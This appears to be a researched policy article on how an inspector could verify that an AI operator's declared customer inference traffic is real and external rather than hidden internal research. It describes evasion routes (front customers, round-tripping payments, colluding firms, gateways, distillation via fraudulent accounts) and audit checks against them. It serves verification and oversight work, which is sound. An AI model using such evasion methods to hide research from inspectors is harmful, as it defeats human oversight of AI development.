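# Checking that AI inference traffic comes from real external users

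## Why would an inspector need to know who sent the requests?

Several recent proposals for slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would cap the computing power that a company may use to build new AI systems but leave it free to sell access to the systems it already has. The operator, meaning the company or state body that runs the data center, declares that a certain share of its machines is answering customers. An inspector, who could be anyone from a private auditor to a treaty body or a rival state, then has to judge whether the declaration is true. This is hard because an operator can also send requests to its own service. If those requests do the research that the agreement restricts, and the operator reports them as customer traffic, the cap does not limit that research.

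### How inference builds the next model

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Inference is the use of the model to answer requests, which doesn't change the weights. Requests and answers are made up of tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Companies measure the computing used for training and inference in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's work by one GPU, the type of processor that does the arithmetic.

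Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, divides the life of a model into three stages: pre-training, in which it learns to predict text; post-training, which refines it; and deployment, in which people use it. An obvious rule for an agreement would be to restrict the two training stages and allow inference. Compliance with it also looks possible to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists the allocation of computing to training or inference among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future.

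But developers also run a lot of inference while making a model. The clearest example is reinforcement learning, a common post-training method. The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, many times. A checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favor what worked. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the model generates it token by token, exactly as it generates an answer for a customer. According to reports that Ord cites, xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4. Developers also use inference to produce synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. A strong model generates proofs and computer programs in bulk, software tests them, and the developer adds the best ones to the next model's training data. OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on the output of many runs of its predecessor, o1.

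An older example shows how much of the improvement can come from inference. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, started with a network that suggested moves. The program played 25,000 games against itself, and in each game it searched ahead by running the network thousands of times, which found better moves than the network could suggest alone. Its developers then trained the network to pick those better moves without the search, and repeated the cycle. Within 72 hours, the program could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It went on to play 29 million games in 40 days. An inspector who counted only the training steps would have missed the games that supplied the training data. Ord thinks a similar cycle could work for language models, though in October 2025 he was unsure whether it would.

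Research agents are another case, and their inference need not produce any training data. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, running programs and reading the results. All of its thinking reaches the chips as inference requests. Agents can write training code, run experiments and look for better algorithms. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

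A rule that restricts training and exempts inference would exempt rollouts, synthetic data and automated research, which together make up much of the work of building a new model. It is more useful to distinguish external inference, which answers requests from customers independent of the operator, from internal inference, which serves the operator's own purposes. An agreement that lets companies continue serving customers must permit external inference. If the agreement is also meant to slow research, its restrictions must cover at least some internal inference.

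### Two requests through the same machines

Suppose an employee of a shipping firm uses the firm's paid account to ask a model to find the bug in a scheduling program. At the same time, a research agent at the operator asks the same model to find the bug in a script that prepares training data.

Each request arrives with an API key, a string of characters that identifies an account. A gateway checks the key, records the request for billing and forwards the text to the serving software, which turns it into tokens and batches the request with others that are waiting. The GPUs first process the whole prompt, then generate the answer one token at a time, making another pass through the model's weights for each token. The answer goes back over the same network link as the request.

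The research agent's request and the shipping firm's can sit in the same batch, where a single multiplication on the chip advances both. That multiplication doesn't involve the API key. An operator may prefer to run its internal work on separate machines, and a research agent's requests may well be longer or more technical than a shipping firm's, but the hardware doesn't require either difference.

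A monitoring device at the edge of the machines would not pick out an individual request either. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, drafts a monitoring system for rival states and follows one request through it. A network tap copies everything that crosses the link and computes hashes, short fingerprints that commit the operator to the data without revealing it. The request passes the tap in one undifferentiated stream with file transfers, administrators' sessions and other customers' traffic. It becomes recognizable again only if the inspector later picks that stretch of the stream at random and the operator has to produce the data that was hashed.

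### What recomputation establishes

In the next step of Cankaya's design, recomputation, the operator hands over the original request and response, along with the details needed to run the request again: the exact weights, the chip type, how the work was split among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Isolated computers inside the operator's facility, some trusted by one side and some by the other, repeat the calculation and compare the result with the record.

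The list of details is long because of rounding. Chips round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a small change may eventually produce a different token. Cankaya argues that if an operator logs these details, the result can be reproduced down to the last bit. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a less strict method for customers who want to check a provider's work. Matching hashes show that nobody has altered the recorded data, and numbers that match within a tolerance for rounding show that the provider did the calculation correctly.

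A successful recomputation is strong evidence that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. An operator could not easily pass off a training run as a conversation, or run an undeclared model under the name of a declared one, because the recomputation would give a different result.

Recomputation gives no evidence about who sent the input. If the log put the shipping firm's name on the research agent's request from the example above, every number in the recomputation would stay the same. The purpose of a request is nearly as hard to establish. An inspector can read the text, or have software read it, and form a view of what the request was for, but an operator that writes its own requests also decides what they look like. Cankaya separates whether a computation followed the rules from whether it took place as claimed, and says that judging use calls for discretion,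 while matching a model against an approved list does not. He also names the covert use of approved models for forbidden purposes as the hardest violation to defend against. Self-generated research requests to a commercially available model fit that description well.

Other work on verification makes the same distinction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates confirming that models and outputs were produced as claimed from confirming that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which presents a design for a tap that neither side has to trust, explicitly does not address whether declared workloads comply with the rules. A customer's independence fits awkwardly into the scheme of Baker and colleagues because it is a fact about a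 person or firm outside the data center, not about models, data or code.

### Compute allocation disclosures

The most detailed scheme so far for sorting a company's computing by purpose dates from November 2026. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that advocates "pacing", by which it means deliberately delaying the arrival of more capable AI. A week later Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out the procedure. A company would keep a database covering every GPU-hour it uses, with each entry assigned to one of four types of workload. All entries would give the type of chip and the time window. The rest depends on the type:

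| Workload | Who | What the company logs | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents it started; the agent that started it |
| External inference | API key or account login | Model, tokens, transcript, whether it feeds into training | None |
| Internal inference | API key | Model, tokens, transcript, whether it feeds into training | AI research jobs it launched |
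| Monitoring (checks for misuse) | Owner of the job | Model, tokens, transcript | The workloads it monitors |

If a customer's contract includes a zero data retention term, the company would keep no transcript of that customer's requests and responses.

In this scheme, internal inference includes evaluations, internal coding agents and reinforcement learning rollouts. Its row in the table is almost the same as the row for external inference. In Dean and Larsen's sample database, the visible difference between an internal and an external API key is that the internal one contains the letters "int". This is a sensible way for an honest company to keep records, but it makes the most important distinction in the table depend on a label that the company assigns, which is a problem for an inspector who doubts the company's honesty.

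The company would use such a database to produce a public summary, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen illustrate the format with hypothetical figures. In their example, 19 percent of computing serves customers and 64 percent goes to capabilities research, which makes models more able. Safeguards against misuse take 4 percent, other research takes another 4, and 7 percent is idle. The last 2 percent is customer traffic that feeds back into training. The example doesn't list internal inference separately, because Dean and Larsen sort it by whether it advances capabilities.

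They then show the same company after it has slowed down. Capabilities work, including the customer traffic that feeds it, falls from 66 percent of computing to 20 percent, and the share that serves customers rises to 51 percent. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that the clearest way to earn money from the freed machines is to run existing models for customers. The shift also makes it much easier to hide capabilities work in the customer category. If a tenth of that 51 percent came from the company's own research agents, the hidden work would use about 5 percent of all its computing, and the company would be doing a quarter more capabilities work than it admitted.

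Dean and Larsen argue that the basic procedure is too weak to verify a slowdown, and they do not claim it would withstand this sort of pressure. They argue that additional auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6 percent. When the proposal appeared on the AI Futures Project's blog the next day as *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the two added that they were "not very confident in any given detail".

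Even a rule that never mentions computing can require the accounting. Lifland considers a delay on internal deployment, under which a company must wait before its own staff and agents may use a new model. To check that no internal workload runs the restricted model, an inspector must be able to tell internal workloads from external ones. If the model is already on sale, someone could also evade the rule by doing AI research through an ordinary customer account and secretly passing the results to the company. The company could also rent a competitor's model for the research. Lifland concludes, with medium confidence in the argument, that nearly every plan for pacing short of switching off the GPUs needs verified allocation of computing. He seems plainly right about internal use, since an inspector can't check a rule about who may use a model without knowing who is using it. Rules that treated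 every request alike, whoever sent it, would avoid this problem, but they would also bind the customers whom the agreement meant to leave alone.

### Agreements and prototypes in December 2026

No international agreement limits AI training or research today. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and set no limits on training. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Later that month the two presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi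 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how that would work.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord whose commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In early December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The newly dated commitments cover safety teams, technical controls and board reviews, and do not require a company to account for how it divides its computing. The companies have at least agreed to hire outside auditors, which a disclosure scheme would need.

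The technology for checking is still at the prototype and design stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current that a single Nvidia H200 processor draws. Such a signal may help separate training from inference, but the shipping firm's request and the research agent's are both inference. Cankaya's system is still a working draft, and some of its parts do not exist yet, including a hardwired version of the device that would strip hidden messages from network traffic. Baker and colleagues likewise wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies they surveyed had not yet been built or stress-tested. The field is also small. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a workshop on treaty verification that drew about 40 people. Cankaya reports that the participants mostly agreed that, in a first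 working system, the operator should declare its workloads and the inspector should check them with devices added to the data center.

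## What makes a user real and external, and how can the claim be false?

When an operator declares part of its computing as customer traffic, it makes a claim about people outside the data center, and no device inside can observe them. Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme defines external inference as computing used to serve customers through an API (the interface that lets other companies' software reach a model), a website or a desktop program. This definition describes the route a request takes, but the operator's own staff can use the same route. A definition that an inspector can test also has to cover who wanted the answer and where it went.

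### Four parts of the claim

To call a request external is to claim four things about it:

- Existence: a real person or organization, distinct from the operator, sent the request or ran the software that sent it.
- Independence: the operator does not control the requester, the requester does not control the operator, and nobody else controls both.
- Own purpose: the requester wanted the answer for its own use and was not acting for the operator.
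- No return: neither the answer nor anything made from it goes back into the operator's research or training.

These conditions can fail separately. Suppose the log lists the shipping firm from the earlier example as the source of a request. If the operator made up the firm, existence fails. If the firm exists but the operator owns it, independence fails, even if the request was about ships. An independent firm could accept a fee to send prompts that the operator wrote, in which case it has no purpose of its own for sending them. Or the employee's question could be genuine, and the operator could still save the conversation and train its next model on it.

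*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) provides a usable legal test for independence. It defines a company's affiliates as those that control it, those it controls and those under common control with it, whether directly or through intermediaries. The test does not cover a firm that the operator only pays, so the requester's purpose needs a separate condition.

For an agreement to limit research, the main concern is whether answers return to the operator's researchers. If one of the operator's accountants uses the model to draft a letter, this doesn't undermine the research limit, even though the accountant isn't a customer. But return is also the hardest of the four to observe, because answers are just text or data and can come back by email, on a disk or inside a purchased dataset. Existence and independence matter largely because they make return unlikely. An independently owned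 shipping firm, for example, has little reason to pass its debugging sessions to the operator's researchers.

An operator might also pay for filler, meaning requests whose answers nobody wants. The AI Futures Project has suggested requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing, for example 70 percent, to serve external customers. An operator with too few customers would then have a reason to create fake demand. GPUs that answer filler can't do research at the same time, so a rule might tolerate some filler. But the operator could later replace it with research requests without changing the totals in its reports.

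Some requests will be borderline under any definition, and companies will describe their work in whatever way keeps it outside the limit. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define the research that pacing should restrict. They wanted a definition that would still work when companies reframe their activities, and they thought it much better to restrict harmless work than to miss work that speeds up AI progress. For customer traffic, that would mean treating a doubtful request as internal until evidence shows otherwise.

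Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need very little computing as negligible, which seems less safe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 processors provide. Scher adds that many ideas succeed in small experiments but fail at larger scale, so advancing frontier AI still takes a lot of computing. A definition of external traffic can help an inspector find that heavy use, but it probably won't stop a few researchers with ordinary accounts from doing work that needs little computing.

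### Hard cases

A person who plans a holiday with a free chatbot is an external user, as long as the operator does not train on the conversation. Payment is useful evidence of a customer, but the definition doesn't require it. Free accounts are harder to verify because they may require only an email address, and one party can open many of them, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack.

A subsidiary of the operator does not count as independent, even if it uses the model only for payroll. Counting payroll as internal is the kind of error that Westover and Sheffield would accept. Products that the operator sells to the public need different treatment. If the operator's email program calls the model to summarize a message for a member of the public, the program sends the request, but an outsider wanted the summary. It makes sense to classify these requests by who wanted the answer rather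 than by which software sent them.

The same approach settles most cases that involve AI agents. An agent that repairs a retailer's website overnight may send thousands of requests that no person types or reads, but the retailer is still the requester. A definition that required a person behind each request would exclude much ordinary business.

Customers that also invest in the operator are independent of it to varying degrees. A company with a small stake passes the control test and may well use the model for its own software. But it also profits if the operator's research succeeds, so, unlike the shipping firm, it has a motive to help the operator. Money flowing in both directions also makes it easier to pass off the operator's own funds as revenue, a practice called round-tripping. Such a customer would still meet the definition, but an inspector would have good reason to examine it early.

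Whether a government ministry counts as an external user depends on who made the promise being checked. If an auditor is checking a private company, a transport ministry that uses the company's model to answer letters is plainly external. In a treaty, the state itself has made the promise, and it may control the operator, the ministry and much of the evidence about both. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that attempts to defeat verification would come from well-resourced states. On that assumption, a treaty would do better to require separate reporting of government use, perhaps with its own limit, than to count it as customer use.

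Two AI companies could also do their research on each other's models. Every request would come from a real, independent company with its own purpose, and no answer would return to the company that served it. All four conditions would hold while both companies continued restricted research. Lifland warned about a company renting a competitor's model, and this is the two-way version. The simplest fix is to treat all the developers bound by an agreement as one party, so that a research request from any of them counts as internal wherever it runs.

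Developers already send research traffic to one another's services, sometimes without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Their aim was distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, to provide scores for reinforcement learning. The accounts were fraudulent, but according to Anthropic the developers behind them were its competitors. An inspector who found accounts like these could easily suspect the operator of inventing customers when outsiders had in fact deceived it.

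A genuine request can change status after the fact. Suppose the shipping firm gets its program fixed in March, and in June the operator adds the conversation to a training set. The same GPU-hours have then served a customer and contributed to research. Dean and Larsen's separate category for such traffic also covers conversations that the operator paraphrases before training on them. But a report published every two weeks can't reflect a decision made three months later, so the operator would have to correct it afterwards. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to train on customer data or anything else they retain from external inference. That rule is simpler, but someone would still have to check whether the operator follows it.

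### Resellers and gateways

Many users buy access through a reseller or a gateway instead of directly from the operator. A gateway offers models from several companies with one API key and one bill. One gateway, OpenRouter, handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). An operator may see thousands of a gateway's users as a single large account.

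When requests come through a gateway, it is better to count the end user as the requester, because the gateway itself has no use for the answers. The operator could make its case more quickly if the gateway counted, since the gateway is a real company with its own owners and buys access for its own purpose, which is to resell it. But anyone, including the operator's own researchers, could then pass as an external user by sending requests through the gateway. Counting the end user would identify those researchers as the requesters, but the operator has no records that prove who the end users are, so the inspector would also need evidence from the gateway.

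That evidence may not be very good. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ten commercial gateways from the customer's side. The tests used standard questions and long conversations to compare the gateways' answers and bills with what they advertised. They found silent substitutions of one model for another and charges that differed from the announced prices. A user might therefore honestly report a month's use of one operator's model when the gateway had sent some of the requests elsewhere. That report would disagree with the operator's log even though nobody had hidden any research.

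Some resellers conceal their users. Anthropic describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers to make detection harder. An inspector with a full list of that network's accounts would still have learned little about who was using the model.

An agreement could count gateway traffic as external only if the gateway can show who its users are, and treat the rest as unverified. Honest gateways that promise their users anonymity would lose business under this rule, as would the operators that sell through them.

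### How a declaration can be false

Most false declarations would take one of four forms. In the simplest, the operator runs internal work under external accounts, so its staff or research agents appear in the log under outsiders' names. A more elaborate form uses a front customer, a company that may have an office and a few employees but acts for the operator. The third uses a colluding customer, an independent firm with a real business that also does some of the operator's work. The AI Futures Project gives the example of an outside company that generates synthetic data or rollouts, filters or grades them and sends them back. It suggests that developers agree not to buy any AI-generated data from outside. In the fourth form, the operator uses genuine traffic for a forbidden purpose, such as training on customers' conversations.

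| Type of false claim | What fails | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work under external accounts | Existence | Identity checks; the source of payments; where requests enter the network |
| Front customers | Independence | Ownership records; key personnel; where the customer's money comes from |
| Colluding customers | Own purpose, and usually no return | Contracts and payments in both directions; the content of requests; interviews with the customer's staff |
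| Genuine traffic put to a forbidden use | No return | Records of training data; data retention settings; interviews with the operator's staff |

Dean and Larsen warn that some of their most worrying attacks, including one involving external compute, can happen without explicit deception. A research team short of GPU-hours might start buying rollouts from a supplier simply because the supplier's usage counts as external. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies' reports explicitly deny such activities. An executive signing the report would then have a reason to ask the research team about its suppliers.

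Bank-style identity checks would help with only some of these. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor computing, describes "know your customer" rules that require a cloud provider to establish a customer's identity, beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), key personnel and stated purpose. Checking identity helps establish that the customer exists, and checking its owners and personnel helps establish that it is independent. But a colluding customer would give a false purpose. Scher's catalog of 28 possible checks includes monitoring requests for restricted research, though a colluding customer could disguise those too. None of the know-your-customer checks tracks where the answer goes after it leaves the data center.

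### Evidence from outside the operator

An operator that invents a customer can also invent a matching account, invoices and usage history. An auditor with full access to the operator's database could therefore confirm that the GPU-hours add up to the capacity of the machines, that the tokens match the invoices and that every API key belongs to an account, even if the customers are fake. An audit that uses only the operator's records tests whether they are consistent, not whether they are true. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about audits of what AI providers charge per token when the provider supplies all the evidence.

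Consistency is still worth checking because outsiders can contradict detailed records. If the log shows 40,000 requests from the shipping firm in March, the inspector can ask the firm whether that is about right. The inspector can't check a vague total for "business customers" this way.

The inspector also has to control how the outside evidence arrives. An operator that forwards a bank statement could alter it first, so the inspector should get the statement from the bank. It is just as important that the inspector choose which customers to contact, because an operator with a thousand real customers and fifty invented ones would introduce the inspector only to real ones.

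Confirming every user this way would be impossible, but it may not be necessary. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips do, outsiders check that the register is correct, and the data center then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. If an inspector applied this method to customers, there would be some traffic left that the inspector could not trace to independent users. That amount would have to be small, because after a slowdown even a modest share of customer traffic could hide a lot of research.

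Outside evidence is also easier to find for some parts of the claim than for others. Banks, company registers and network operators have some information about whether a customer exists and who owns it, but almost none about whether a training team later used the customer's conversations. The engineers who assemble the training data are the most likely to know that. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its computing, if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties. This approach depends on a government that wants violations exposed, so it suits a domestic rule better than a treaty between rivals.

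## Can payment records show that customers are genuine?

Payments are an obvious place to look for evidence that a customer exists, because banks and card companies keep records of them that an operator can't edit. These records show whose account the money came from, but not necessarily how it got into that account. An operator can therefore create a fake customer by putting money in the account that pays.

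### From the invoice to the bank

Suppose the shipping firm from the earlier example used $20,000 worth of tokens in March. The operator's billing system counts the tokens, calculates the charge and issues an invoice. If the firm pays by card, a payment processor sends the charge over a card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank approves it, and within a few days the processor pays the operator, minus a fee of about 3 percent. Processors usually combine many customers' payments into one deposit, so the operator's bank statement may show only the processor's name. The shipping firm's name appears in the processor's records, on the firm's card statement and in the firm's own books, where an accountant records the charge as a software expense.

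Large customers more often pay by bank transfer, which puts their names on the operator's statement. A sale through a cloud company hides the name again. A customer might buy the model from Amazon's cloud service, as one line on a bill that also covers storage and servers. Amazon collects the money, keeps a commission and passes on the rest. 龙's article *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites Reuters as reporting that customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025 and that Amazon and Google were collecting 60 percent of it.

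| Record | Who holds it | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice and sales ledger | Operator | Operator, without outside help |
| Card charge | Processor and the bank that issued the card | An employee of either company |
| Cloud bill | Cloud company | Cloud company, which may also be an investor in the operator |
| Transfer or deposit | Both parties' banks | Operator can forge a copy; changing the original takes a bank employee |
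| Purchase ledger | Customer | Customer, if it works for the operator |

Comparing these records for the same payment makes forgery much harder, since the forger would need accomplices at several companies. But a front customer can open an ordinary bank account, receive money from the operator and pay the invoice, and all the records of that payment will be accurate.

### Asking the bank and the customer

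Financial auditors also have to check whether a company has invented sales. One of their main tools is external confirmation, a direct inquiry to a customer or bank. Under International Standard on Auditing 505 (ISA 505), the auditor decides whom to ask and what to ask them, checks the address, sends the request and receives the written reply directly. The audited company may have to authorize its bank to answer, but it should never handle the reply.

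A positive request asks the customer to reply whether or not it agrees with the figure. A negative request asks for a reply only if the customer disagrees, and ISA 505 treats it as weaker evidence because an invented customer won't reply to dispute the figure. If the customer doesn't answer a positive request, the auditor has to look for other evidence, such as payments received later. If management refuses to let the auditor send a request, the auditor must ask why and consider whether the refusal suggests fraud.

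An inspector of AI traffic could use this procedure almost unchanged. The inspector would write to the shipping firm at an address from a company register, not from the operator's files, and ask what the firm paid in March and from which account. Under ISA 505, auditors can also ask about side agreements, so the inspector could ask whether the operator, or anyone acting for it, had given the firm money or a refund. The inspector would need the operator's customer list, which the operator would be reluctant to hand over.

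An audit firm could write to all of Anthropic's large customers, but it could only sample the smaller ones. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together they supplied 74 percent of revenue. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of roughly $230 each.

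An inspector could also start with the very largest customers. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that the top five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that none supplied more than 10 percent. In 2025, two customers that the prospectus doesn't name accounted for 12 percent each. With revenue this concentrated, an inspector could check a lot of it through a few thorough investigations, but a single colluding customer of that size could hide a great deal of research.

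The main weakness of external confirmation is that a front customer will confirm everything, because it did receive the invoice and pay it. Auditors have a separate standard, ISA 550, for related parties. These include affiliates like those in California's SB 53, but also people and companies that have significant influence over the audited company without controlling it. Auditors must ask management for a list of related parties and stay alert for any that management left out. When a large transaction falls outside the company's normal business, they must read the contract and consider whether the deal makes commercial sense. An inspector could likewise ask whether it makes commercial sense for a two-year-old company with six employees to spend nearly all its money on one operator's model.

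ISA 550's definition of related parties is less suited to a treaty. Under it, two companies are not related merely because the same state controls both, unless they do significant business with each other or share resources significantly. That is practical in countries where the state owns many firms. A treaty inspector should instead treat an operator and a customer owned by the same state as related until shown otherwise.

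Testing only for control would also miss some large investors. Anthropic's prospectus describes a class of shares that is held mainly by strategic business partners and carries no vote except where the law requires one.

### What it costs to buy from oneself

An operator might pass off its own money as revenue by round-tripping it. For example, it could pay a consulting firm $100 million for advice. The firm passes the money to a front customer, which spends it on the operator's model and uses the model for the operator's research. The operator's accounts then show $100 million in sales, and every transfer really happened.

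The deception costs the operator only the fees that outsiders keep along the way, and perhaps some tax, because the $100 million comes back. If the operator records the consulting payment as a business expense, the expense cancels out the false income and the operator owes no extra tax. If it records the outgoing money as an investment in the front customer, it can't deduct the payment immediately, so the false income is taxable. At the US federal corporate rate of 21 percent, the tax would be $21 million, although a company with enough past losses might not have to pay it yet.

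The table gives the cost of a $100 million round trip at several fee rates. The 16 percent rate is roughly what Amazon and Google kept from sales of Anthropic's models in 2025, according to the Wallstreetcn article. The other rates are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out tax relief on the fees.

| Fee rate | How the money might travel | Cost if the outgoing money is deductible | Cost if it is not |
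|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Direct bank transfer | $0.1 million | $21.1 million |
| 1% | Transfers through several shell companies | $1 million | $22 million |
| 3% | Card payments | $3 million | $24 million |
| 16% | Purchase through a cloud company | $16 million | $37 million |

The operator doesn't need $100 million on hand either. If it bills the front customer monthly, the same sum of about $8.3 million can circulate between them twelve times a year.

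The computing adds no cost, since the operator wanted to do the research anyway. But the fees are a larger share of the computing cost than of the customer's bill. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.28 billion in revenue, or almost $7 for each dollar of that spending. At the same ratio, a front customer with a $100 million bill would use about $15 million worth of computing. A 3 percent fee on the bill would add a fifth to the cost of the hidden research, and a 16 percent fee would more than double it.

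The ratio also makes large-scale hiding easy to notice. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in those six months. To pass off 5 percent of that research as traffic from front customers paying normal prices, a company with the same finances would need about $3.3 billion in false sales, a fifth of its total revenue. It could need less by giving the front customers a steep discount, so an inspector should ask why any customer pays far less than others do. If prices fell for every customer, the company would also need less in false sales.

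To find a round trip, an inspector has to trace the money back past the customer's account to whoever paid the customer. A government can usually order banks to reveal this, but a private auditor normally can't. Accounting rules help a little, because US rules generally make a company subtract payments to a customer from the revenue it reports from that customer, unless it receives a distinct product or service in return. An operator would therefore have to disguise the outgoing payment, and if it sells shares to the public, it would also be deceiving its shareholders. More people in its finance department would have to keep the secret, and prosecutors would have a second reason to investigate.

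In the AI industry, however, large sums already flow in both directions for ordinary reasons. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper, while Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade (Fortune, 2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. All three also resell its models. These deals are public and don't imply deception. But if a partner invests $5 billion and later buys $100 million of the service, an inspector can't tell whether the operator's own money paid for the purchase, because money from different sources mixes in a bank account.

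Operators also have reasons unrelated to research limits for exaggerating sales. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). An inspector who found a front customer would still have to determine whether the operator was using it to hide research or to impress investors.

### Wirecard, Luckin Coffee and crypto exchanges

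Wirecard, a German payment company, reported large profits from card payments that partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines supposedly processed for it. It told its auditor, EY, that the proceeds were in trustees' bank accounts in Asia. In June 2020, EY refused to approve Wirecard's financial statements because it could not verify €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's balance sheet. The two Philippine banks where the money was supposed to be, BDO and BPI, said Wirecard was not a client and the documents confirming the balances were false. Each bank linked a false document to one of its junior employees. Wirecard then said the money probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency a week after EY's refusal. In 2022, a Munich court declared the company's 2017 and 2018 financial statements void.

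The banks' answers settled the matter, but they came years late. The Financial Times reported that EY had earlier relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard instead of asking the Singapore bank that was supposed to hold the money. In a simpler check in 2019, the newspaper's journalists obtained a list of customers whose payments the Dubai partner was supposed to process and contacted them. Several said they had never heard of the partner. KPMG, the accounting firm Wirecard hired for a special audit, concluded in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner business for 2016 to 2018 was real, partly because the partners had not cooperated.

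Wirecard's partner firms are the worrying part of the case for an inspector of AI services, because they stood between Wirecard and its customers much as cloud companies and gateways stand between an AI operator and its users. Amazon and Google are far better known than Wirecard's partners were and have much more to lose from making a false report. A smaller reseller in a country that the inspector can't visit would deserve less trust.

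Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain, used something closer to round-tripping. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in December 2020 that the company used related parties to create more than $300 million in false sales between April 2019 and January 2020. To hide the scheme, employees added more than $190 million in false expenses, altered bank records and set up a fake operations database. The false sales inflated reported revenue by about 28 percent for the period ending June 2019 and 45 percent for the period ending that September. Luckin agreed to pay a $180 million penalty.

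The first strong evidence against Luckin came from people counting its customers. In January 2020 the investment firm Muddy Waters, which profits when the share prices of dishonest companies fall, published a report by an anonymous group. The group had hired about 1,500 people to watch and film Luckin's stores. They recorded 981 full days of trading and collected more than 25,000 receipts. The group estimated from these that Luckin had overstated the number of items sold per store by at least 69 percent in the third quarter of 2019 and 88 percent in the fourth. Luckin denied it, but an internal investigation in the spring found the fabricated sales. Counting customers was useful because Luckin could not change the number of people entering its stores by faking its database. An AI service has no stores to watch, so an inspector would need another outside count, such as internet traffic.

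Crypto exchanges show how common fake sales can become when they cost almost nothing. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li, Tang and Yang, 2023) tested transaction sizes on 29 exchanges to find wash trades, in which the buyer and seller are the same party. People tend to trade in round amounts, while a program that produces fake trades may not. The first digits of genuine amounts also tend to follow Benford's law, under which about 30 percent are ones. Trades on regulated exchanges fitted these patterns, but trades on many unregulated exchanges did not. The paper estimated that on average more than 70 percent of the volume that unregulated exchanges reported was fake. High volume moved an exchange up the rankings that attract customers, and faking it cost little because the exchange paid the trading fees to itself.

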